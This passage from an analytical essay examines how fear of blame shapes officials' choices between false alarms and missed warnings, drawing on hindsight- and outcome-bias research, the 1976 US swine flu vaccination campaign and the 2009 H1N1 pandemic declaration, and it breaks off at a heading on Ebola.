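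People can have good reasons to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that when we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that she ignored a danger, and that it makes sense for governments to hold inquiries into disasters more often than into successes. Letting the result count is a bias when we already know everything she knew. Even with this bias, the score after a death in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment was 0.45, still slightly on the side of thinking that the physician was right.

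Participants in the bypass case judged only a decision to act, so the experiment can't show whether people are equally hard on a physician who waits. Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to a false alarm. They described gambles and revealed what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. Participants thought less of the person's reasoning when the rejected option turned out well. After a needless evacuation, everyone can see that staying at home would have been fine.

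Blame based on results wouldn't necessarily distort an official's choice. If her penalty for a missed flood were 99 times her penalty for a needless evacuation, she would sometimes be penalized for bad luck, but her threshold for evacuating would still match the town's. Penalties out of proportion to the harm would distort her choice.

### Seeing the danger as obvious

Hindsight bias changes how likely people think an outcome was, whereas outcome bias can affect even people who know the exact odds. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), participants read descriptions of events and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Being told that a particular outcome had occurred made people rate it as more likely, even if the report was false. It also changed which details they thought were relevant. When asked to predict the estimates of people who hadn't been told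 the outcome, they still guessed too high.

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 252 results from 95 studies. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Chen's team also reproduced a related 1977 experiment, finding an effect of 0.40 among 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Hindsight bias is better established than the replications of the original experiment suggest, because many other studies support it.

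Hindsight can make either error look worse. After a year without a terrorist attack, people in one study remembered rating an attack as less likely than they actually had, according to McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther's *A policy maker's dilemma* (2011). In another study cited there, people eligible for jury service were much more likely to find a railway company negligent and an accident foreseeable if they knew the accident had happened.

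For rare disasters, however, the effect is probably lopsided. If forecasters gave a flood a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, people can't lower their estimate by much, but if it does happen, they may come to think the chance was 20% or 50%. After a flood, an official who reasonably stayed silent at 0.5% may seem to have ignored a clear danger, while one who ordered an evacuation at 10% and saw no flood looks unreasonable only to people who now put the chance below 1%.

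The courts add to this imbalance. In many legal systems, criminal negligence requires foreseeable harm, and courts judge foreseeability after the harm has occurred. Most studies have found that hindsight influences negligence judgements, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. A missed warning that leads to deaths is also much more likely to reach a criminal court than an unnecessary evacuation that makes people lose a night's sleep.

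Omission bias reduces the blame on an official who waits, but only until the outcome is known. If disaster strikes, outcome bias and hindsight bias lead people to judge her more harshly, as they do a colleague who raised a false alarm. Omission bias is likely to matter most when the precaution itself can injure people, as a vaccine can, and least when a false alarm would disrupt only one night but a missed warning could leave a town under water.

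### Blame for attacks that nobody prevented

McGraw and colleagues studied how blame varies with the likelihood and severity of a disaster by asking people how much they would blame the US government for failing to prevent various terrorist attacks. Their experiments therefore measured blame for missed warnings, but not for false alarms, such as closing an airport over a threat that came to nothing.

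In principle, people wanted the government to consider how likely attacks are. When 60 students chose how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget, 55% wanted a balance between the likelihood of attacks and their consequences, 27% wanted it to concentrate on the likeliest attacks, and 17% on the most severe. Almost nobody wanted it to concentrate on the attacks the public would blame it for most.

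In the first full study, 111 Princeton students rated blame for attacks on six landmarks, including the Empire State Building and the Golden Gate Bridge. At the end of the hour-long session, in what seemed to be a separate questionnaire, they rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack.

| Means of attack | Average blame (0 to 6) | Average perceived likelihood (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
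| Hijacked plane | 3.50 | 3.69 |
| Rocket launcher | 3.04 | 3.35 |
| Truck bomb | 2.90 | 4.70 |

The students blamed the government most for the hijacked plane, although they thought a truck bomb was more likely and both attacks had the same results in the descriptions. Their ratings of blame and likelihood were almost unrelated, with a correlation between 0.06 and 0.09.

The students also assigned similar blame regardless of how many people would die. Half read that each attack would kill about 50 people, and half read that it would kill about 300. The correct ratio between the two kinds of blame depends on how much harm a disaster would do. If people react in much the same way to 50 deaths and 300, the ratio can't be right for both, so blame can't give officials the right threshold in both cases.

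People do take the size of an attack into account when they can compare it with others. In the third study, 115 adults considered twelve attacks ranging from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion. Each person rated a single quality, such as blame, severity or likelihood. Average blame correlated at 0.80 with the ranking of attacks by casualties and had no significant relationship with likelihood. But the public usually judges a real disaster by itself, so the Princeton result may be more realistic.

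For the second study, McGraw and colleagues surveyed 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, who were familiar with weighing probabilities. Each member rated fourteen attacks for either blame or likelihood, then said how much priority each attack should have in the budget. Priorities had an average correlation of 0.63 with blame and only 0.23 with likelihood. Among members with a doctorate and at least ten years' experience, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.20.

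In the third study, blame and budget priority were also strongly correlated (0.79). Once the researchers controlled for how severe or upsetting the attacks were, the correlation fell below 0.36 and was no longer significant. This points to a simpler explanation than even experts spending money to avoid blame. People may give an attack both a large budget and a lot of blame because it is terrible.

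After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that nobody could have foreseen them. The fourth study suggests that this is a weak defence. McGraw and colleagues showed the twelve attacks to 180 adults and gave half of them a ranking of how likely each attack was, said to come from experts. People who saw the ranking gave more of the budget to more likely attacks, and the correlation between budget and likelihood rose from almost zero to 0.67. Blame was unrelated to likelihood with or without the ranking. The groups were small, with about 18 people for each type of rating, and the contrast between budgets and blame just missed statistical significance in the analysis of individual answers.

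McGraw and colleagues may overstate the conflict when they conclude that officials have to choose between preventing terrorism and preventing blame. Nobody blames a government for an attack that never happens, so an official who cared only about blame would still have reason to worry more about likely attacks than unlikely ones. Her priorities would be wrong where blame is out of proportion to harm, as it was for the hijacked plane and the truck bomb.

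### Lost trust and lost votes

Unlike blame in a questionnaire, losing people's trust has practical effects for an official. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed people about tornado warnings and compared their answers with the US National Weather Service's records. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves when they next heard a warning.

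How accurate people thought the warnings were depended partly on the warnings and tornadoes they had experienced and partly on their knowledge and background. This seems to conflict with Trainor and colleagues' finding that a county's real false alarm rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. The results may differ because Ripberger and colleagues asked about accuracy in general, which includes missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, and people may remember missed tornadoes better.

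If each false alarm reduced trust as much as each missed warning, false alarms would do more damage overall because they are much more common. Participants in Ugarov and colleagues' experiment did treat the two errors alike when bidding for hints, but their lives were not in danger. People hit by a tornado without warning might take far longer to forgive the forecasters than people who spent an evening in the basement because of a false alarm.

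Politicians can also lose votes. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. A government that failed to prepare may therefore regain some support by spending generously on relief, and so lose fewer votes over a missed warning. But spending on preparedness is different from raising an alarm, and voters who don't reward that spending may not punish it either. The finding is better evidence of how little politicians gain by preventing a disaster than of how much they lose by raising a false alarm.

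## What happened to the officials who acted early on swine flu in 1976?

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine appeared to paralyse a small number of recipients, the press called the campaign a fiasco, and the official who had proposed it lost his job. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to find out how the decision was made. *The Swine Flu Affair*, which they finished in 1978, draws on interviews with most of the people involved, so we know unusually well what blame those people expected.

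### Six weeks from the laboratory to the White House

In January 1976, flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One of them refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On February 12 a laboratory at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu, a relative of the virus that killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918. Further tests brought the total to 13 cases and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had been infected.

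People under 50 probably had no immunity to the swine flu virus. Many specialists also believed that flu pandemics came roughly every eleven years and that the next was nearly due. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's virology laboratories in 1976, concludes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that there is no such cycle. The apparent pattern depended partly on counting the 1947 flu as a pandemic strain, which it wasn't.

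The CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on March 10. By then nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. Most of the advisers later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. They had to decide quickly whether to order vaccine because manufacturers grew it in fertilised eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply, and would soon slaughter the roosters. The advisers agreed that production should go ahead and that the CDC should plan how to give the vaccine.

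CDC staff thought they would be blamed whatever happened. If there was no pandemic, people would accuse them of crying wolf. If there was one, people would be angry that they couldn't get a shot in time, or would catch some other illness and decide that the vaccine didn't work. In the simple model of blame, an official receives no blame for a correct alarm. If she receives an amount H, her threshold becomes F/(F+M−H), so with F at 3, M at 7 and H at 2 it rises from 30% to 37.5%. People thinking only of themselves might well have kept quiet. Neustadt and Fineberg think the staff went ahead because they had joined the CDC to prevent disease.

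David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo recommending mass vaccination on March 13. He called a pandemic a "strong possibility", although the experts' unspoken estimates of the chance ranged from 2% to 20%. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews treated a possible pandemic as certain. He also assumed that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918, which hardly anyone at the March 10 meeting expected. He later explained that a politician had to act if the chance was above zero, because he "can't face the electorate later" and say that 2% or 5% had seemed too low to spend money on.

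President Gerald Ford's aides warned him that he could not win politically. One saw Sencer's memo as "a gun to our head", because somebody would leak it if Ford turned it down. On March 24 Ford consulted a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who had private doubts. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to hold off vaccinating until the threat proved real. Ford went straight to the press room with Salk and Sabin and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

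### How the memo compared the two errors

Sencer's memo set out four options:

- Do nothing.
- Have vaccine made for everyone, buy part of it for people in federal programmes, and leave the rest to the market.
- Have the federal and state governments vaccinate everybody.
- Do the same with the help of private doctors.

He recommended the last. One objection he listed to doing nothing was that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

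Officials seldom compare a false alarm with a missed warning so plainly in writing. As a statement about the public interest, the sentence means that C is small next to L. The campaign would cost an estimated $134 million, so at a 2% chance of a pandemic it would be worthwhile if it would prevent more than $6.7 billion in losses during one. But the sentence is about what "the Administration" could tolerate, so it can equally be read as advice about blame, meaning that Ford would suffer less for wasting money than for letting people die. In this case both readings lead to the same decision.

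*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes the memo's four options differently and gives the sentence as a reason for mass vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg reprinted the memo two years after Sencer wrote it, so their version is probably the accurate one, though the argument is the same in both.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison counts only the money spent on a false alarm. A vaccine given to 200 million healthy people can also injure some of them. *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the campaign had also taken funds from programmes for controlling venereal disease and immunising schoolchildren. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, nobody warned Ford about side effects, lawsuits or the damage to his own credibility.

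### The option to make the vaccine and store it

Sencer's four options did not include making the vaccine, storing it, and starting vaccinations only if the virus spread. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, had suggested this on March 10. He thought doctors should be reluctant to put foreign material into anybody's body, let alone 200 million bodies. As a *New York Times* reporter who was there remembered it, Alexander asked at what point in the progress of the disease and the preparations the government would stop getting ready to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, and nobody answered.

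Alexander was soft-spoken and had a reputation for caution, which made him easy to discount. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, had dismissed the idea with his own staff the day before and didn't encourage Alexander to say more. Sencer later reported to Washington that the committee was unanimous, and nobody invited Alexander to the White House.

Sencer's staff did have a good argument. People become immune about two weeks after vaccination but fall ill within days of infection, and air travellers could carry the flu across the country before clinics opened. The CDC estimated that most states would need two to three months to vaccinate everyone, while a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two. Neustadt and Fineberg doubted some of the CDC's assumptions, such as that emergency clinics would close one day a week. One state health commissioner told them that his state could have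 finished in six weeks.

Fear of blame was also a reason not to store the vaccine. A senior colleague, either John Seal of the National Institutes of Health or Harry Meyer, who regulated vaccines, warned Sencer that if people died in a pandemic, the public would learn that officials had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Seal could not remember which of them had said it. An official who stores a vaccine before a pandemic looks worse than one who never had any, even if the stored doses save many lives.

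In April the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended close surveillance and listed bulk storage first among the uses for any vaccine. The advice turned out to be right, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, argues that the WHO's experts had little choice because hardly any country outside the United States could have made enough vaccine for a mass campaign. Dehner also thinks stored vaccine would probably have come too late, since the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 both peaked within six months of their discovery.

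By June there had still been no further outbreaks, and trials had shown that one dose did not work well in children. Sabin changed his mind and called for storing the vaccine and training local volunteers to give it quickly. Sencer and his deputy, William Foege, opposed him, and most of the advisers sided with them. State officials said their plans were too far along to change.

### Vaccination, side effects and dismissal

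The next obstacle was legal, because courts had begun to hold vaccine manufacturers liable for injuries. In May, one company asked the government to cover most of its legal costs. In June the insurers refused to cover any of the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. The insurers were less worried about large awards than about the cost of defending thousands of baseless claims. Congress showed little sympathy until early August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days it seemed that the illness might be swine flu. It was Legionnaires' disease, but by the time laboratories had ruled out flu, a bill was moving through Congress, and Ford signed it on August 12. People who believed the vaccine had injured them would now claim against the federal government. Sencer and Millar think the manufacturers'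 demand convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

Vaccinations began on October 1. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link between the vaccine and the deaths. Donald Millar, who ran the campaign at the CDC, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on an ordinary day, so some were bound to die soon after a shot. Neustadt and Fineberg fault him and his colleagues for not explaining this beforehand.

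In November, doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere reported that patients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal form of paralysis, after vaccination. A comparison across eleven states suggested that the vaccine increased the risk. Officials could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had measured, so they suspended the campaign on December 16. In eleven weeks it had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any previous flu season. In January 1977 the CDC's advisers estimated the risk of developing the syndrome after vaccination at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the usual risk, and the risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

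Meanwhile, Jimmy Carter had beaten Ford in the presidential election. On February 4, 1977, Califano's deputy told Sencer that he would be replaced. The news leaked three days later, during a televised meeting about whether to release some of the suspended vaccine. Reporters there saw Califano take Sencer aside to talk, and many people concluded that Califano had dismissed him on the spot for the swine flu campaign.

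The swine flu campaign was only part of the reason Califano replaced Sencer as CDC director. Califano's team believed the campaign had made Sencer less effective, but also that more than ten years was too long to run the CDC. Califano accepted his advisers' recommendation to release vaccine for people at high risk, including doses that protected against both swine flu and another strain. He then chose Foege as the next director, although Foege had joined Sencer in arguing against storing the vaccine. This suggests that Califano did not want to punish everyone who had supported early vaccination.

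The claims lasted much longer. By December 15, 1978, the government had paid about $36,600 on 11 claims and rejected 326. Another 2,959, totaling about $3 billion, were pending. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) examined how quickly the Justice Department was handling them.

### What people objected to

Krause, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases at the time, remembers the public and many scientists accusing officials of overreacting. That accusation covered several complaints, and officials would have had to do something different to avoid each one.

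People who objected to the alarm thought that one outbreak in one camp was too little evidence for a national campaign. To satisfy them, Sencer would have had to order little or no vaccine. People who objected to the injuries could have accepted the order if the vaccine had stayed in storage. Some public health specialists went further and thought that starting the campaign was immoral, because the head of the CDC's monitoring team had expected some neurological side effects, though he didn't know how common they would be.

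Others objected to Ford's role in the campaign. CBS reporters suspected a political motive because he was fighting for the Republican nomination when he announced the plan and because CDC scientists had told them it was unjustified. Neustadt and Fineberg looked for such a motive and concluded that Ford simply wanted to protect people's health. Like them, Sencer and Millar think the president should not have led the campaign, partly because his involvement made it harder to change or stop. A health official could have announced the same plan.

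The GAO focused on how the government had managed the decision. *The Swine Flu Program* (1977) said that the health department had "lost its gamble". Its main recommendation was that officials who must act on very little scientific evidence should decide in advance at what points they will formally reconsider. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered in June, July and December.

The July review suggests that the auditors were right. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. Most specialists privately thought the danger was shrinking every week, but Cooper had not started with a number, so he had no estimate to revise. Suppose he had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and thought that if one was coming, there was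 a 75% chance of seeing more cases by July. Four months without any would have reduced his estimate to less than 3%.

According to Dowdle, researchers asked 15 scientists and epidemiologists in April and May 1976 to estimate the chance of further swine flu outbreaks, and the group put it at 10%. The group also expected any epidemic to look more like those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918.

Neustadt and Fineberg would have gone further than the auditors and made officials say before they started what evidence would change their course, and to what, as Alexander had asked. They suggest that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a stated size.

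### Whether overreaction was the better error

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They put the campaign's cost at $137 million, less than $500 million in 2005 dollars, while the cost of a pandemic could have been astronomical. They believe public health leaders must be willing to take risks on the public's behalf, and that in 1976 the government "wisely opted to put protection of the public first".

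Neustadt and Fineberg don't dispute that the government should have acted in March. They mainly criticize Sencer for combining two decisions that had different deadlines. He had about two weeks to order the vaccine, but months to decide whether to use it. By presenting both as a single "go or no go" choice, he pressed Ford to commit to vaccination long before Ford needed to.

Each pair had reasons to see the matter as they did. Sencer had lost his post at least partly because of the campaign, and Millar had run it. Neustadt and Fineberg were working for the man who had removed Sencer, and they knew that no pandemic had come, which makes a cautious plan look wiser than it may have seemed at the time.

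If 200 million people had been vaccinated and 1 in 2 million had died as a result, the vaccine would have killed about 100. With a 2% chance of a pandemic, vaccinating everyone in advance would still have saved lives on average if it prevented more than 5,000 deaths in a pandemic. This rough calculation supports Sencer and Millar against anyone who would have done nothing. But if storing the vaccine would have saved half as many lives in a pandemic, because some people would have received it too late, vaccinating in advance would have been better only if it could prevent about 10,000 deaths or more. If storage would have worked almost as well, that threshold would be far higher.

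The calculation leaves out paralysis and money, and in March 1976 nobody knew the vaccine's risk of death. Still, it shows why a general preference for overreaction can't settle the dispute. Ordering the vaccine was a cheap precaution against a terrible loss. Injecting it before the virus spread was a separate precaution that itself harmed people, and its value depended mostly on how fast the states could have used a stockpile. Neustadt and Fineberg show that the CDC's estimate was open to question, but they don't prove that storage would have worked. On the evidence available by October, waiting looks better to me only if I accept the states' faster estimates.

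### Whether the episode made later officials slower

Michael Lewis argues in *The Premonition*, his 2021 book about Covid-19, that Sencer's removal made the CDC more cautious in the pandemic. In a passage quoted by Mal Warwick on Books, he says the removal left the agency afraid to take any action that might later bring blame. The Tyee's *Hot Pandemic Book Poses Danger* (2021) summarises the book's related claim that, after the swine flu scare, presidents put political friends in charge of the CDC to keep it from embarrassing them.

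The dates don't fit this well. Califano replaced Sencer with Foege, a doctor who had helped eradicate smallpox. According to Business Record, Lewis himself places the breaking point in 1983, when Foege resigned because Reagan appointees would not let the CDC publicise a study on the dangers of giving children aspirin. The White House made the director a presidential appointee only after that.

In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006) writes that he and his colleagues may have acted too soon on swine flu and too slowly on AIDS, which appeared in 1981 while he was still in his post. He doesn't say that the first experience caused the second. Nobody knew what caused AIDS in 1981, and there was no vaccine to order, so he might have been just as slow if the Fort Dix outbreak had never happened.

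US officials had also been slow before 1976. Dehner notes that the 1957 and 1968 pandemics peaked before any country could vaccinate enough people to protect its population. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* describes the government's planning before 1976 as mainly a reaction to each new virus. Blaming the swine flu episode for later delays therefore requires showing that officials were slower after 1976 than they had been before, and Lewis's evidence is largely what people at the CDC remembered decades later.

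There is better evidence that health officials lost some credibility because of the episode. A network science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and had now "lost its innocence". In early 1978 Califano asked Congress to pay for flu vaccine for people at high risk, a far smaller programme than Sencer's. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a proposal from "the same folks who brought us swine flu", and Congress had not approved it when Neustadt and Fineberg finished their book.

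## Was the 2009 H1N1 pandemic declaration a false alarm, and did the backlash slow later ones?

Unlike the Fort Dix virus, the H1N1 swine flu virus of 2009 spread around the world. On June 11 WHO declared a pandemic, its first in more than 40 years (Abeysinghe, *Contesting a Pandemic*, 2017). Most people who caught the virus recovered without treatment. By the following spring, European politicians were investigating whether drug companies had influenced the declaration. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported that rich countries were disposing of vaccine they couldn't use while poorer ones were still waiting for theirs.

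### A pandemic defined by spread

WHO raised two alarms, and critics mainly attacked the second. In April it declared a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, which bind 194 countries. In June it raised its flu alert from Phase 5 to Phase 6, the top of the scale. Phase 6 meant that the virus was causing sustained community outbreaks in more than one region of the world, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus*.

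WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, explained the declaration at a press conference (*Transcript of statement by Margaret Chan, Director-General of the World Health Organization*, 2009). Laboratories had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries, and in several countries it was no longer possible to trace who had infected whom. She expected the pandemic to be of "moderate severity", at least at first, and did not expect a sudden jump in deaths. But up to half of the severe and fatal cases were in previously healthy young and middle-aged people, and she thought poor countries might fare worse. The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said the declaration was a statement about geographic spread and "not in itself a cause for alarm" (*Ban stresses preparedness as UN declares global flu pandemic*, UN News, 2009).

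A mild virus could meet these criteria because a new flu virus can spread widely even if it kills few patients. The 1918 virus killed one patient in 50, while the risk communication specialists Sandman and Lanard roughly estimated that the 2009 virus killed one in 5,000. Governments could conclude from Phase 6 that the virus was coming, but not how much harm it would do. They needed to know both to decide how much vaccine to buy.

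Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, according to *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report by British MP Paul Flynn for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body. Some of the contracts dated from just after the scare over bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Klaus Stöhr, who had led WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said the plans had always been based on a severe event.

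That spring, WHO made matters worse by changing its description of a pandemic. One of its web pages had said that flu pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The new wording said they could be mild or severe, and a spokeswoman called the old wording an error. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and former member of the assembly, argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had loosened its definition.

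Sandman and Lanard compared WHO's successive plans and concluded that the 1999 and 2005 versions would have required it to declare a pandemic sooner. The 2009 version, in preparation since 2007, contained wording about geographic spread that justified waiting. But they also thought WHO misled people by denying any change, because its documents had treated severity as relevant for years.

### The charges and the replies

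Wodarg had started the investigation in December 2009 with a motion titled "Faked pandemics". In his report, Flynn accused WHO of vastly overrating the danger, and health authorities more widely of wasting public money and frightening people. He also raised the suspicion that drug companies had influenced the declaration, but did not identify any decision that a company had changed. JP Morgan expected vaccine makers to earn $7 billion to $10 billion from the pandemic. WHO refused to name the members of the Emergency Committee that advised Chan, so outsiders couldn't check whether any of them had links to drug companies.

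He also suggested a motive that requires no corruption. He used the term "umbrella phenomenon" for policy makers' tendency, when the danger is uncertain, to choose whatever will protect them from accusations instead of the best solution. Such officials have much more to fear from a missed warning than from a false alarm. Keiji Fukuda, Chan's special adviser on the pandemic, told Flynn that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine than a severe one with too little. Like the memo that launched the 1976 campaign, his remark can be read as a judgement about the public interest or about blame.

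At a hearing in January 2010, Fukuda defended early action with the preparedness paradox: "If we are successful no-one will die, no-one will notice anything" (KFF's *WHO Addresses Handling Of H1N1 At Council Of Europe Meeting*). But vaccination can't explain why the pandemic was mild. In December 2009, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Ireland reported that only about 10% of their people had been vaccinated. In the United States, the epidemic peaked before most people could get the vaccine.

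WHO commissioned its own review, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had investigated the 1976 campaign with Neustadt. Flynn welcomed the choice of Fineberg but objected that John Mackenzie, the head of the Emergency Committee, was also a reviewer. Mackenzie later resigned from the review, and its report lists him as a witness.

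Fineberg's committee had full access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and drug company representatives. It found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. It also found that WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Flynn himself reports that Britain, China, Japan and about a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic, so some of the pressure on Chan was to wait.

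The committee also argued that critics should judge WHO only by what it knew at the time. In Mexico, 58 of the first 899 hospital patients studied became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. Data like these help justify ordering vaccine in the summer of 2009, though hospital records can't show how many people had the virus and stayed at home.

They are a weaker defence of what WHO said later. Before 2009, WHO had often cited 2 million to 7.4 million deaths as the best case for a pandemic. Sandman and Lanard complained in early 2010 that WHO had never told the public that H1N1 would kill far fewer people than that unless it became more dangerous. WHO did not declare the pandemic over until August 10, 2010.

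Fineberg's committee largely rejected the objection to the decision to declare a pandemic but accepted much of the criticism of how WHO had explained it. It criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of severity, for rewriting its web pages without notice and for holding fewer press conferences after June. WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to shield them from outside pressure, but this made people suspect that WHO had something to hide. When WHO finally published the names, it disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which it had judged serious enough to exclude anyone.

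### How many people died

By August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide from the pandemic. WHO estimated at the time that ordinary seasonal flu killed 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. The two figures can't be compared directly, though doing so could make the pandemic look trivial. Seasonal estimates come from statistical models, whereas a death could be confirmed only if the patient had been tested. Chan had asked countries to limit testing because it used up scarce resources, and many poor countries could test hardly anyone.

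Researchers later modelled the pandemic's death toll too. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues combined estimates of how many people fell ill and what share of them died, then adjusted for countries with higher death rates from respiratory disease. In 2013 Lone Simonsen and colleagues extrapolated from the death records of about 20 countries.

| Measure | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|
| WHO's best case for a pandemic, before 2009 | 2 million to 7.4 million |
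| Confirmed by laboratories | About 18,500 |
| Dawood and colleagues, first year | 151,700 to 575,400 |
| Simonsen and colleagues, respiratory deaths from April to December 2009 | 123,000 to 203,000 |
| Seasonal flu in an ordinary year | 250,000 to 500,000 |

Someone who uses the laboratory count will probably call the declaration a false alarm. Modelled estimates suggest that the pandemic killed about as many people as an ordinary flu season or somewhat fewer, but its victims were much younger. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, according to the WHO review. Children were seven times more likely to die than in a typical flu season, and working-age adults were twelve times more likely.

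Even Dawood's highest figure is less than a third of the lowest figure in WHO's best case. So whichever count we use, governments that had prepared for a severe pandemic faced a much milder one, and in that sense they had a false alarm. Chan's June announcement holds up better, because she had predicted wide spread and moderate severity.

National forecasts of deaths were also too high. In August 2009, advisers to President Obama described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and later estimates of the toll were about a fifth of the middle and top of that range. British officials had published a figure of 65,000 deaths but had recorded 360 by January 2010. Flynn describes the 65,000 as what the health department expected, although the department had presented it as a worst case.

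Simonsen and colleagues found that death rates in some countries in the Americas were almost 20 times as high as in Europe, which may help explain why the strongest protests came from Europe. Abeysinghe points out that critics there used WHO's own figures to argue that the pandemic was mild, while also questioning whether anyone could measure deaths from flu. The epidemiologist Tom Jefferson, for example, told the assembly that only 7% to 15% of people with flu symptoms really have flu. If so, estimates of flu deaths in ordinary seasons are also in doubt, and critics can't use them to show that 2009 was milder.

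### The French minister who bought too much vaccine

France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for a population of about 65 million, expecting each person to need two. Most people turned out to need only one, and few came forward, with only 5.7 million vaccinated by March 2010. The government cancelled 50 million doses and sold others abroad, but 25 million were left and would expire by the end of the year. Flynn puts the final vaccine bill at €365 million. The pandemic had killed 312 people in France by April. The press and opposition politicians mocked Bachelot, and both houses of parliament opened inquiries.

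Given a 5% chance of a severe pandemic, spending €365 million on vaccine would have been worthwhile if the vaccine could prevent more than €7.3 billion in losses. That supports buying a lot of vaccine early and cancelling part of the order once one dose proved sufficient. But cancelling could make it harder for a government to get vaccine later. Daniel Vasella, the head of the drug company Novartis, warned that in the next pandemic manufacturers would favour governments that had been "reliable partners", KFF reported.

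Poland's health minister, Ewa Kopacz, had refused to buy any vaccine because manufacturers wanted up to three times the price of seasonal flu vaccine and expected the government to take full responsibility for side effects. By 2010 her decision looked much wiser than Bachelot's. But if the virus had become deadlier in autumn 2009, Poland would have had no vaccine, and she might have been the one facing an inquiry.

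In March 2020, French hospitals ran short of masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. People remembered that Bachelot had also built up large stocks of masks, and some of those who had mocked her said she had been right. That July she testified to a parliamentary inquiry and then returned to government as culture minister.

The records only partly support the idea that her successors let the stocks run down to avoid the same ridicule. A French Senate inquiry found that the state still had 754 million surgical masks at the end of 2017, seven years after the backlash. Two years later it had about 100 million. In between, tests showed that most of the old masks no longer met the standard, and health officials ordered far too few replacements.

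The state had also stopped replacing its more protective FFP2 masks, after a 2013 directive made employers responsible for supplying their own staff. The documented reasons for the decline in stocks are expiry, cost and this shift in responsibility, though memories of 2009 may also have made ministers less willing to pay for new masks.

The 2020 mask shortage also only partly vindicates Bachelot, because masks are useful against many diseases, while a stockpile of her H1N1 vaccine would not have helped against Covid-19.

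### Whether the backlash delayed the Ebola declaration

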